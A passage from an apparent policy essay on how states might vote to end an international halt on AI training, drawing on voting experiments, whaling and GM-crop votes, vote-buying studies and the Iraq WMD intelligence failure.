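| 1 | 57% | resume | prolong |
| 2 | 75% | resume | resume |
| 3 | 29% | prolong | resume |

A single favourable result is a fairly good sign here, because it rules out the fault that would have made all three favourable, but three favourable results are a bad sign. Somebody who makes the best decision in each row is right 68% of the time, while following the majority of the results is right 49% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. No threshold does much better. Requiring only one favourable result gives 52%, and requiring all three gives 34%.

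Fehrler and colleagues report that participants performed poorly overall and that groups were about as accurate as individuals. According to the summary by Sasahara and colleagues, people often treated the correlated draws as independent. The fault in this game is much more common than anyone would expect in real safety tests, and the groups consisted of three people rather than fifteen governments. But the participants knew exactly how the fault worked and how often it occurred, and a government would know neither. It seems unwise to hope that states will become suspicious of unanimous evidence by themselves, and a delay after a unanimous yes would not require them to.

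### Votes under unanimity

Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted that jurors who need a unanimous verdict will sometimes vote to convict against their own evidence. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this with groups of three and six, under majority and unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

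Whether this makes unanimity worse than majority rule depends on the size of the group. If clues are right 70% of the time and the two errors are equally bad, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reasoning implies that, under unanimity, voters whose clue points to innocence should vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six. The group of three would then convict an innocent defendant 14% of the time under unanimity, compared with 22% under majority rule. The group of six would do so 19% of the time under unanimity, compared with 7% when four votes are enough. Unanimity should therefore do less harm in a council of two or three governments than in a council of fifteen.

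More generally, people change how they vote when the threshold changes, which matters to a drafter. The tables that apply the same voting rates to thresholds of 8, 10 and 12 don't account for this, and they are least reliable at 15, where voters have the strongest incentive to vote yes against their own evidence.

It is doubtful that people reach such votes by the reasoning in the theory. According to Kawamura and Vlaseros, Esponda and Vespa (2014) found that participants struggled to work out when their vote would be decisive, even with feedback, hints and experience. In other recent experiments, people simply voted sincerely. Foreign ministries have more time and mathematical expertise, so they may follow the theory more closely than these participants did.

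If states vote one after another, later voters may follow the earlier votes instead of their own evidence, which economists call herding. According to Kawamura and Vlaseros, Hung and Plott (2001) found some herding in a laboratory experiment on sequential voting under majority rule, and it made decisions less accurate than if everyone had voted on their private information. Under unanimity, Ali and colleagues (2008) found much the same strategic voting as Guarnaschelli and colleagues, whether people voted at once or in turn. A simultaneous ballot is therefore a sensible and easy precaution for a treaty with a majority threshold.

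### Talk and conflicting interests

In all but a few of these experiments, people voted without talking to each other first, whereas diplomats talk before they vote. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion. They also varied whether group members wanted the same outcome or had conflicting interests.

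Without discussion, the three rules led to different outcomes, in the directions that theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and made decisions more efficient throughout, which is close to what Gerardi and Yariv's theorem about free communication implies. If fifteen governments talk at length and settle the matter before they vote, thresholds of 10 and 12 may produce much the same decisions, so the choice of threshold may do little to control the risk of a false resumption.

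However, discussion only reduced the differences between voting rules. The result also depends on members being open to persuasion, so it would not apply to blocs of governments that vote the same way whatever they hear.

When voters have known and conflicting leanings, people in laboratory experiments are more honest than theory predicts. Le Quement and Marcin (2017) studied committees whose members knew one another's preferences and could each send one message before voting. Members rarely lied. Their behaviour was consistent with a mixture of two types: a large majority who told the truth and voted for the option favoured by most of the announced clues, and a minority who lied when it benefited them and then voted for what suited them. *Why Do Committees Work?* reports another experiment with private clues, messages and a vote under majority or unanimity rule. Groups in that experiment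 also did better than theory predicts because their messages were truthful.

A naive majority is good for a group as long as the strategic minority is small. Governments may not divide in the same way, because they will choose and brief their delegations to protect national interests when negotiating over a technology worth trillions of dollars. Concern for reputation may also make people less honest. Kawamura and Vlaseros cite an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes (2015) in which people who cared about how they looked tended to misreport their information, so more transparency could leave the group worse informed. A treaty body that published the minutes of its technical discussions would face this problem, even if publication had other merits.

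*Too Good to Be True* gives some reason for optimism about divided groups. In some of its groups, two members earned two thirds more for being right about one colour than about the other, while the third was neutral. The treaty equivalent would be two members who lean towards resumption and a neutral third who has a favourable test result. If results are independent, she has a reason to hide hers, because one favourable result is enough to persuade the other two, while she would want at least two. If the tests may share a fault, hiding it is dangerous, because the other two may also have favourable results and would need her report to see that all three agree and that something may be wrong. Fehrler and colleagues predicted that members would be more honest when a common fault was possible, and they were. Governments that disagree about resumption might likewise share their findings more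 readily if they all took seriously the possibility that every test has the same flaw.

After discussion, groups often hold more extreme views than their members held on average beforehand, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Enke and Zimmermann suggest correlation neglect as a possible cause. If the members have all read the same material and each treats the others' opinions as new information, the group counts that material many times. Fifteen ministers who each formed a mildly favourable view from one laboratory's report could leave a conference quite confident. To guard against this, each delegation could explain the basis for its view before stating the view.

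### From paid volunteers to governments

Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's main experiment earned between about €10 and €25 for an hour and a half. Tripling the stakes left the neglect of correlation unchanged, so low pay is probably not the main cause. Expertise and time are more important differences between these participants and ministries, which can spend months on a safety case and hire statisticians to trace where each report's data came from. Most of the participants did well once they attended to the overlap, and professional analysts should be able to do at least as well, provided that laboratories and intelligence services tell them where the overlaps are.

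In other respects the laboratory task was easier than the one governments would face. Kawamura and Vlaseros told their participants that the expert was right 70% of the time and that each private clue was right 65% of the time. Nobody can give a government such figures for a frontier AI evaluation. Participants who knew that a public clue was less accurate than their own mostly disregarded it, but a government may not know which is less accurate.

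The payments also don't reflect how much worse one error may be than the other in a resumption vote, which does most to determine the threshold. Kawamura and Vlaseros's participants lost the same amount whichever box they wrongly chose, and even the biased members in *Too Good to Be True* valued one correct answer less than twice as much as the other. Somebody who thinks a false resumption is 50 times as bad as a false prolongation faces a very different choice, and might defer less to a favourable expert report. These experiments therefore cannot supply a threshold for ending a halt, and a treaty's calculations should not use their error rates as estimates for states. A closer test would make participants lose many times as much money for one error as for the other, withhold the accuracy of the evidence, and recruit the officials who would brief their governments before a real vote.

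## How states have voted when they had the same scientific advice

Participants in laboratory votes usually earn money only when the group is right, so most have little reason to vote against the evidence. National interest often gives governments a reason to do so. Its effect should be easiest to see where all the governments had the same official scientific advice, because differences in evidence then explain little of why they voted differently.

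If the same countries vote no year after year, the cause must be something lasting, such as an interest, a value or a low tolerance of risk. Random misreadings of the advice, like those of the voters in Dietrich and List's model, would spread the no votes over different countries from one ballot to the next.

These lasting causes are much harder to tell apart. Suppose a scientific body puts the odds that an activity is safe at 100 to 1, and three governments vote against allowing it. The first thinks that wrongly allowing it would be 200 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it. The second thinks it would be 50 times as bad, but distrusts the scientists and cuts their odds to 33 to 1. The third is protecting a competing industry and would vote no whatever the odds. Their votes are identical, so a single ballot can't reveal these different reasons. If better evidence raised the odds to 1,000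 to 1, the first two should switch and the third should not, so comparing votes before and after a change in the advice is more informative. That comparison still couldn't distinguish the third government from one with a moral objection to the activity.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote, decided in 1982 to halt commercial whaling from 1986 and has never lifted the halt. Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), changing the catch rules requires the support of three quarters of the members voting. The Commission needed that majority to impose the halt and would need it again to lift it. If neither side has three quarters of the votes, the existing rule stays in force.

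The whaling convention requires changes to its rules to be "based on scientific findings" and to take into account the interests of the whaling industry and of people who buy whale products, so governments were never meant to vote on the science alone. An outvoted government can avoid a new rule by objecting in time, as Norway did with the moratorium, or by leaving the convention with about six months' notice.

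All members of the International Whaling Commission get their advice from the same Scientific Committee. By the early 1990s the committee had spent years on the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for calculating how many whales a fleet could safely catch. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, a report from June 1993, describes the formula as highly cautious. It would forbid catches from any population below 54% of its natural level and would let populations climb to more than 70%. The committee's roughly 100 members backed it unanimously, and adopting it would not have committed the Commission to ending the moratorium. The Commission declined to adopt it at a meeting in Kyoto that May. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, then resigned the chair, saying that the reasons were political and had nothing to do with science.

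A reader disputed this in *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter to the same newspaper, arguing that nobody outside the committee had yet established what its computer simulations were supposed to show. The objection has some force, because a unanimous committee working from one set of simulations still provides only one body of evidence. But doubts about the simulations can't have been the main obstacle to lifting the moratorium, because the Commission endorsed the formula a year later and still kept the moratorium. According to *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental diplomacy, members then wanted an inspection and observation scheme before using the formula. They negotiated over that scheme until 2007, when the Commission recognised that it had reached an impasse.

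The British government explained its position in Parliament three days after the Kyoto meeting (Hansard, 1993). John Gummer, the minister responsible, said that Britain could not accept the formula as a basis for lifting the moratorium until it was satisfied about inspection and about humane ways of killing whales. Gavin Strang, for the opposition, argued that whalers would flout any quota and that only a total ban would be enough. Glenda Jackson said that her constituents thought humane whaling was a contradiction in terms. Gummer replied that governments had set up the Commission to manage whaling, not to abolish it.

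These views all supported the same British vote. Evidence that inspectors could catch cheats might have resolved Strang's doubt about quotas, and a better harpoon might have met one of Gummer's conditions, but no discovery about whales or harpoons would have satisfied Jackson's constituents. Gummer also called the survival of the moratorium Britain's prime purpose at Kyoto, so an outsider could wonder whether his conditions were tests that whaling might one day pass or arguments for a position already taken.

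A good reply to Hammond's complaint is that a government can accept the science and still vote no because it thinks killing whales for profit is wrong. If it is wrong, an accurate estimate of a safe catch does not make it right. The Scientific Committee can say whether a catch would deplete a population, but the Commission votes on whether whaling should resume. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters share a question with one correct answer, and these governments did not, so counting how often they followed the committee does not measure their competence.

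Three ballots at the Commission's 2018 meeting in Brazil help show how far the ethical view extended. All three proposals needed a three-quarters majority, and each proposal's backers said the Scientific Committee's work supported it.

| Proposal (2018) | For | Against | Share in favour | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch limits for aboriginal subsistence whaling | 58 | 7 | 89% | 49 | passed |
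| Whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 39 | 25 | 61% | 48 | failed |
| Japan's package to allow commercial catches | 27 | 41 | 40% | 51 | failed |

The first proposal could not have passed so easily if most opponents of Japan's package had objected to all killing of whales. The European Union, Australia and New Zealand opposed commercial whaling but supported this proposal, so they apparently objected to the commercial purpose or the risk of large-scale hunting, not to every killing. The United States, which proposed the catch limits together with Russia, Denmark and St. Vincent and the Grenadines, also had an interest in passing them because native communities in Alaska hunt whales.

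Some opponents of Japan's package did give scientific reasons. The EU pointed to unresolved differences over the number of minke whales in the Antarctic, and Costa Rica said that many species had barely recovered. But according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Resolution on Way Forward of the IWC* (2018), when Japan lost an earlier vote in 2014 and asked the governments that had opposed it for their reasons, most simply restated their support for the moratorium. Japan was not neutral about the science either. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the scientific aims of its Antarctic research programme did not justify killing so many whales. When Brazil said that the Scientific Committee had reviewed the sanctuary proposal favourably, Japan replied that there was no scientific evidence that a sanctuary was needed.

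Japan's package would also have changed the voting rule so that a simple majority could pass any proposal that a committee of the Commission had recommended by consensus. One such committee would have consisted only of governments "committed to promoting sustainable whaling", so its consensus would have given other members very little information, for the reason Thompson gives about a coalition of the willing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Japan at the International Whaling Commission* suggested that the plan might simply move the dispute from the Commission to its committees.

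In *A History of Efforts to Fulfill the International Whaling Commission's Dual Responsibility*, the Japanese foreign ministry blames the three-quarters rule for the long deadlock. But the package fell well short of even a simple majority, so it would have failed without that rule. Of the three ballots in the table, only the sanctuary vote would have had a different result under simple majority, and Japan voted against the sanctuary.

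On 26 December 2018 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) announced that Japan would leave the convention. From July 2019 it would hunt whales commercially in its own waters, stop hunting in the Antarctic, and calculate its catch limits by the Commission's method. The International Whaling Commission's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) adds that Japanese scientists would keep working with the Scientific Committee as observers. Japan's willingness to continue the scientific work after giving up its vote suggests that the dispute was not mainly about the number of whales.

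States that agree on a formula can still make different political choices when they apply it. At the 2018 meeting, the EU accused Norway and Iceland of using a version that the Commission had not approved. Iceland replied that the Scientific Committee had offered a range of settings and that it did not have to use the one the EU preferred. How far below its natural level a whale population may safely be kept depends partly on how much risk governments will accept, which biologists cannot decide for them.

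### Recruiting members and rewarding votes

Any country can join the Commission, even if it has no coast and has never hunted whales. *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015) describes how membership changed. Most of the countries that joined between 1976 and 1982 were rich and had no commercial whaling, and their arrival helped produce the majority for the moratorium. From 1991 to 2006 membership rose from 40 to 70. Many of the new members were poor countries that voted with Japan, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali, while Luxembourg and several other European countries joined the opposing side. News reports accused Japan of using aid to recruit supporters, and credited British diplomacy with recruiting many opponents of whaling, though not in exchange for aid.

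Under the three-quarters rule, each new opponent of a proposal offsets three new supporters, so recruitment helps opponents much more. Japan's package faced 41 no votes in 2018 and would have needed 123 yes votes to pass. That was 96 more than it received, and the Commission had only 89 members. A simple majority would have required only 15 more. This may be why Dippel suggests that Japan aimed its efforts at lesser questions, which are decided by simple majority. Japan's side narrowly won one of these votes in 2006, on a declaration criticising the Commission's direction.

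Most members voted in blocs. Of 163 proposals between 1991 and 2006, the United Kingdom voted with Japan on four, and the United States did so on two. Several countries that received aid switched sides. Antigua and Barbuda voted with Japan on 15% of proposals in 1995 and on all of them in 1997, and Panama later went from nearly complete agreement with Japan to none. No finding about whales could easily explain why countries switched in opposite directions.

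Dippel tested whether aid moved with the votes. He studied aid to 148 countries between 1982 and 2006 from Japan and from three opponents of whaling, the United States, the United Kingdom and France. He combined three comparisons: a recipient's aid before and after it changed its voting, recipients that changed with those that did not, and Japan's aid with that of the other three donors. If votes matter, a country that starts voting with Japan should get more aid from Japan and less from the other three, whereas a country that became more popular with all donors for some unrelated reason should get more from all four.

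In the full sample, a country that voted with Japan received about $11 more Japanese aid per inhabitant a year, and between $8 and $12 less from the other three donors. Japanese aid did not rise significantly before a country joined Japan's bloc, but it was $9 higher a year afterwards and $18 higher from the second year on. These are large increases, since the average recipient got about $7 per inhabitant from Japan. Aid from the other three, by contrast, had already begun to fall about three years before the switch. Once Dippel allows for this earlier decline, he no longer detects a punishment in the full sample, although he still finds one among countries that were already members.

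The pattern fits Japan rewarding votes, perhaps those of countries that had recently lost Western aid, but it does not prove that the aid changed anyone's vote. The small Caribbean islands that most influence the estimate for Japan might have come to share its view that people should be free to use the sea's resources, and Japan might then have favoured them as friends. Dippel's estimates hardly change after controlling for how often each recipient agrees with each donor in the United Nations General Assembly, so general friendship is probably not the explanation, though a shared interest in fishing still could be.

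*Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolsak, 2007) and an earlier study of small states in Latin America and the Caribbean by Jonathan Strand and John Tuman also examined whether Japan's aid was linked to whaling votes, but their evidence is weaker. Dippel objects that both studies looked only at Japanese aid, so they had nothing to compare its changes with. When he repeated their analyses, the results disappeared if he either compared each country with itself over time or accounted for the dependence between a country's figures in successive years.

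The cost of such votes matters for any treaty that gives each member one vote. For a country of 100,000 people, $18 per inhabitant is $1.8 million a year. Miller and Dolsak note that whaling matters little to Japan's economy, and its value there is largely cultural. A government that expected to earn billions from resuming AI training could afford to spend far more and to pay for far more votes.

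A secret ballot stops a buyer from checking whether a government voted as agreed, but it may also make votes cheaper to buy. Japan, the country most often accused of buying votes, proposed secret ballots at every meeting from 2001 to 2006, and the Commission refused. Dippel suggests that Japan may have wanted them because whaling had little public support in most of the countries that voted with it. Secrecy would have protected those governments from criticism at home and perhaps lowered the price of their votes. An AI treaty that used secret ballots to keep states from copying one another would run the same risk.

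### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union provides a larger set of votes, in which the states had even more uniform advice. A company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop there must first submit it to the European Food Safety Authority, which gives one opinion on its safety. If the opinion is favourable, the European Commission, the EU's executive, normally drafts an authorisation and the member states vote on it, first in a committee of national experts and then, if necessary, at a higher level. Approval requires a qualified majority, in which larger countries have more votes. From 2007 to mid-2013 that was at least 255 of 345 votes, and an abstention or an absence had the same effect as a no.

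*EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) covers votes on 50 crops between 2003 and 2015, with 61 ballots in the expert committee and 57 at the higher level. The member states reached a qualified majority once in the committee and never at the higher level, although the safety authority had found all 50 crops safe.

The failures alone do not show that governments voted for reasons other than safety. If each of the 27 governments had independently voted yes 70% of the time, a qualified majority would have occurred in about a third of ballots under the 2007 rules. If each had voted yes half the time, it would have occurred in about 2%, close to the actual rate. The pattern across countries is much better evidence. At the higher level, Austria voted against every crop and the Netherlands for every crop, whereas a government that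 judged each opinion afresh and misread 30% of them would have voted no about 17 times in 57. The other long-standing members all varied their votes at least once, but the country voting still explained the results far better than any feature of the crop. Whether the plant was maize or oilseed rape, or resisted insects or weedkillers, made no apparent difference.

Smart and colleagues did not try to explain why countries differ, but Mühlböck and Tosun (2018) did, in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, for all the requests that ministers voted on between 2004 and 2014. They found that public opinion, party politics, and each country's structure and economic interests all significantly influenced the votes. These predictors suggest that ministers represented their countries, but they do not show whether the ministers acted on interests or values. A minister who follows a hostile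 public may share its moral objection, respect its lower tolerance of risk, or only want to be re-elected.

The voting rule also made it easier for governments to vote no. If the states do not reach a qualified majority for or against a crop, the result counts as "no opinion", and the decision goes back to the European Commission. Agence Europe, a news agency in Brussels, notes that this happens even when most states oppose the authorisation. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* explains that the Commission must ultimately follow the safety authority's advice and approve the crop. A government could therefore please opponents of modified crops at home while knowing that the imports its farmers used as animal feed would probably go ahead. By 2015 the EU had authorised 61 modified crops for import and processing, and one for cultivation.

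Deadlock in the Whaling Commission kept a ban in place although the scientific advice tended to go against it, whereas deadlock in the EU usually meant that the scientific advice was followed even though many governments had voted against it.

Both cases are famous for their conflicts, so they do not show how often governments ignore shared advice. According to Smart and colleagues, the EU's member states normally reach a high level of consensus on other subjects. The vote on aboriginal whaling also shows that scientific advice can win a large majority when few members have strong reasons to resist it. A vote on ending an AI halt seems more likely to resemble the contested cases, because more money would be at stake and fear would be greater.

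### Judges and temporary Council members

Even a professional duty to be impartial may not stop voters from favouring their own states. The fifteen judges of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, have such a duty, and they hear the same arguments and read the same documents. In a statistical study of their votes published in 2005, Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own, and weaker evidence that they favour states with similar political systems. Judges voted for their home states about 90% of the time.

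That figure limits how accurate the judges can be. Suppose each of the two states in a dispute has a judge on the court, and each judge sides with his own state 90% of the time. The two must then disagree about who should win in at least 80% of cases, and one of them is wrong each time. Even if both are right whenever they agree, their average competence cannot exceed 60%. Home-state judges may be sincere, because a lawyer trained in a country's legal tradition may find that country's arguments more convincing, but the effect on the vote count is the same.

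Few of the court's judges come from a state that is a party to any given case, so the others can usually outvote them. In a vote on ending an AI halt, every voter would be in the same position as those few judges, because the result would affect its own country.

The other check concerns the United Nations Security Council, where ten of the fifteen seats rotate among countries for two-year terms. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker reported in 2006 that a country's aid from the United States rises by 59% when it joins the Council, and its aid from the United Nations by 8%. The increase is larger in years of important diplomatic events, and it ends when the country leaves. This design has an advantage over the whaling studies because countries take turns, so a country rarely joins just when donors have some other reason to favour it.

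However, Dippel points out that votes in the Council are usually unanimous, so membership data cannot show whether the extra aid depends on how a country votes. The aid might instead reflect a temporary member's greater prominence. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* partly addresses this problem by using records of how members voted between 1960 and 2015, and finds that allies of the United States receive more bilateral aid when they vote with it. It remains uncertain whether those allies, or the islands that supported Japan, would have voted differently without aid.

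### Turning advice into a decision

Even if a treaty set up an excellent scientific body to say when AI training is safe, states might still vote on other grounds. The whaling case suggests that voting separately on the finding and on what to do about it could be a partial remedy. The Commission endorsed its catch formula in 1994 but kept the moratorium, which made it hard to present the dispute afterwards as one about the formula. States could likewise vote first on whether the safety evidence meets a standard fixed in advance, and then on whether to lift the AI halt. Hammond's resignation shows the limits of this approach. In 1993 governments declined to accept a finding even though it committed them to nothing, probably because they could see that accepting it would be a step towards lifting the moratorium.

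Another approach is to let the advice take effect without a new vote. The Whaling Commission did this on a small scale in 2018, when it agreed to renew aboriginal catch limits automatically every six years if the Scientific Committee advises that the hunt would not harm whale stocks. Chile, Costa Rica and Argentina objected to that clause. Chile wanted the hunting countries to justify how many whales they needed, as well as meet the scientific condition. The EU's procedure for crops is similar because a favourable opinion normally prevails unless a qualified majority rejects it.

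This choice matters a great deal when some states never change their vote. In the earlier example, four of the fifteen states always vote to resume and five always vote to prolong. If ending the halt takes 12 votes, it never ends, because at most ten states will vote to resume. If the scientific body's advice instead lifts the halt unless 12 states object, the halt always ends, because at most 11 will object. Under both rules, the six states that weigh the evidence have no influence on the result.

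In the second case, the halt would be as safe as the scientific advice. If the scientific body wrongly declares unsafe training safe one time in ten, the rate of false resumption is 10%, and states have no vote that could lower it. With fifteen truth-seeking states and a threshold of 12, the same faulty evidence produced a false resumption only 3% of the time, but past votes on whaling and crops give little reason to expect fifteen such states.

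## A case of shared intelligence: Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, many governments shared a false belief about its weapons, whereas in the disputes over whales and modified crops, governments often rejected advice that most experts accepted. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged, in a joint paper called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the war an American-led team searched the country and found no biological weapons, no large chemical stocks and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. The *Case Study* (2005) of the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush had set up, concluded that the agencies had been wrong on all of these points.

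### One informant and a hundred reports

The judgment on biological weapons depended mainly on the belief that Iraq made germ agents in laboratories mounted on trucks and railway wagons. Nearly all the evidence for this came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the team that searched Iraq after the war, he said that there were seven mobile units and that three had begun production.

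Germany's intelligence service controlled the informant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The Germans questioned him, would not let the Americans question him, and passed what he said to the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the agency sent almost 100 reports to the rest of the American intelligence services. One of its officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that it was only a conduit and that checking the informant was the analysts' job. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent, technically plausible and in line with what they already knew.

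Official language grew more certain. In December 2000 analysts wrote that a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq could produce agents in mobile units, and the October estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. All but the first of these statements came after the last of the hundred reports.

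The estimate attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. The Commission counted four.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | about 100 | the CIA declared his reports fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | he took back his statement in October 2003 |
| A man linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | the Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
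| A fourth source | 1 | the Commission judged him problematic too |

The warning about the exile group's source came five months before the estimate, but nobody withdrew his original report, so analysts went on using it. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the same sources when he addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, both main American inquiries found that his claim about biological weapons depended mainly on Curveball.

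A hundred reports from one informant justify no more confidence than his word alone, just as the five agency reports justified no more than the one test they all relied on. The Commission saw the same danger in the President's daily briefing, where repeated reports on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from one source. Enke and Zimmermann's participants made the same mistake, although they could see the overlap. The CIA officer who dealt with the Germans assumed there were other streams of reporting, and later said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

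Agreement among intelligence services added little evidence. In December 2002 a CIA official noted in Curveball's favour that all the services at a meeting the previous year had judged his core reporting reliable. But they were all judging the same man's statements, and a CIA station reported a month later that nobody had been able to verify them. Some services also had doubts that they did not express officially. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that parts of Curveball's behaviour were typical of fabricators, yet it continued to back his reports. That autumn, by the CIA officer's account, a German representative told him over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator and that the German service would deny this view if pressed. Drogin and Goetz, also writing for the Los Angeles Times, interviewed five senior German intelligence officials who said they had warned the Americans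 that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone make them. The officials had a motive to say so afterwards, but the April 2002 message shows that at least some doubts reached Washington before the war. A government that knew only its allies' official positions would have counted three or four endorsements without learning of the doubts.

Britain also received Curveball's reports through a foreign intelligence service. The Butler Committee, which conducted the official British inquiry, found in its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) that British analysts had called his claim uncorroborated until September 2002, when a new informant described mobile fermentation equipment. The informant was suspicious of the equipment's stated purpose, which was to make protein for food or animal feed, but he did not connect it with biological warfare. The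 government nonetheless presented his report as corroboration in its public dossier. The fourth source in the American list had also described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, so the two governments may have been counting the same person.

The chain also introduced an error. British officers who questioned Curveball after the war concluded that the agent he described would have been a wet slurry, which does not keep well. The reports that reached London got this detail wrong. The Butler Committee concluded that accurate reports would have removed the main evidence that Iraq held recently made stocks.

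### Many believers, few sources

Other major intelligence services also thought that Iraq had banned weapons. According to the Butler Committee, other countries widely shared Britain's broad conclusions, and those with doubts mostly questioned whether the evidence amounted to proof. Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspectors, later wrote that his gut feeling had been that Iraq still kept banned items.

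Far fewer countries had evidence of their own. Britain had five main human sources on Iraq. After the war, its intelligence service still regarded two of them as fully reliable, and those two had given a less worrying picture than the rest. Australia had almost no evidence of its own. The Parliament of Australia's *The Independence of the Assessments* reports that about 97% of the country's intelligence on Iraq came from partner agencies. Australian analysts generally accepted those agencies' ratings of each source's reliability, and they received no material on Iraq from France or Germany.

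The shared assumption that Iraq had banned weapons made the errors worse. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee found the October estimate's main judgments were overstated or went beyond the underlying reports. The Independent reported that the senators blamed "group think" and that their chairman called the episode a "global intelligence failure". The assumption was reasonable at first, because Iraq had used chemical weapons and hidden whole programmes from inspectors. But analysts came to hold it so firmly that contrary evidence could not weaken it. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images showed a wall across the route Curveball's trailers supposedly took. American analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and had been put up to deceive them.

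Some analysts read the same material differently. Australia's two assessment agencies saw identical intelligence, but the Parliament of Australia's *The Accuracy of the Assessments* describes one as sceptical throughout and the other as markedly more assertive from mid-September 2002. Canada is a stronger example, because its analysts mostly reached the right answer with largely the same intelligence as their American, British and Australian partners, according to Alan Barnes in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. They asked what else a revived nuclear programme would need, and noticed that nobody had seen most of it. They were also willing to believe that the lack of evidence might mean Iraq had no weapons. Barnes directed a division of the Canadian assessment office, so he is praising his own colleagues, and he admits that they could not rule out a smallpox weapon.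 In explaining their success, he gives most weight to the lack of political pressure in Ottawa, whereas the Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that such pressure had influenced the American assessments.

In the model of shared evidence, states misread common evidence independently. Canada's experience shows how valuable an independent reading can be, but also its drawbacks. Some Canadian officials asked why they should trust their own tiny office over the vast American agencies. When Canada declined to join the invasion, the United States cut the flow of intelligence on Iraq to Canada for several months.

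### What the inspectors were finding

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were the nearest thing to a separate source. They chose some sites using intelligence from governments, but they collected their own physical evidence by taking forensic samples at suspected sites and checking trucks at random. On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of forbidden activity in mobile facilities. According to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, the US and British governments ignored much of what the inspectors learned in four months, although American nuclear experts were among the inspectors.

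Shared assumptions can lead analysts to discount evidence even from a separate source. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the laboratories exist, and inspectors carry out five independent searches, each with a 50% chance of finding them if they do. If all five find nothing, the analyst's confidence should fall to 22%. But an analyst who thinks Iraq hides things so well that each search has only a 10% chance of success will still be 84% sure. The CIA went further. In a memorandum for a senior official, it treated years of fruitless searches by earlier inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

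An outside check did correct one claim. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. State Department analysts doubted them almost at once, but for months the CIA did not examine whether they were genuine. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognised them as forgeries as soon as it received copies. One of them referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its earlier reports on the deal rested on the same forgeries and recalled those reports. The inspectorate had no secret source in Niger. It contributed a fresh examination of documents that Washington already had. Britain had separate intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, which the Butler Committee still found credible.

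### Two votes in the Security Council

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 by fifteen votes to none. The Council declared Iraq in breach of its duty to disarm, offered it a final opportunity to comply, strengthened the inspections and warned of serious consequences. A government could support all this because it was sure Iraq had banned weapons, because it was unsure and wanted to find out, or simply because it hoped to delay a war. The members were not voting on whether Iraq had the weapons. A unanimous yes on that question from fifteen independent judges of competence 0.7 would have implied odds of 331,000 to 1 that it did.

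The new inspections gave the Council the kind of delay that a treaty might require after a unanimous yes. On 24 February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution to clear the way for war. It needed nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Bulgaria supported it. France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria opposed it, and the other six members would not commit. On 17 March the sponsors gave up without a vote, and the invasion began three days later.

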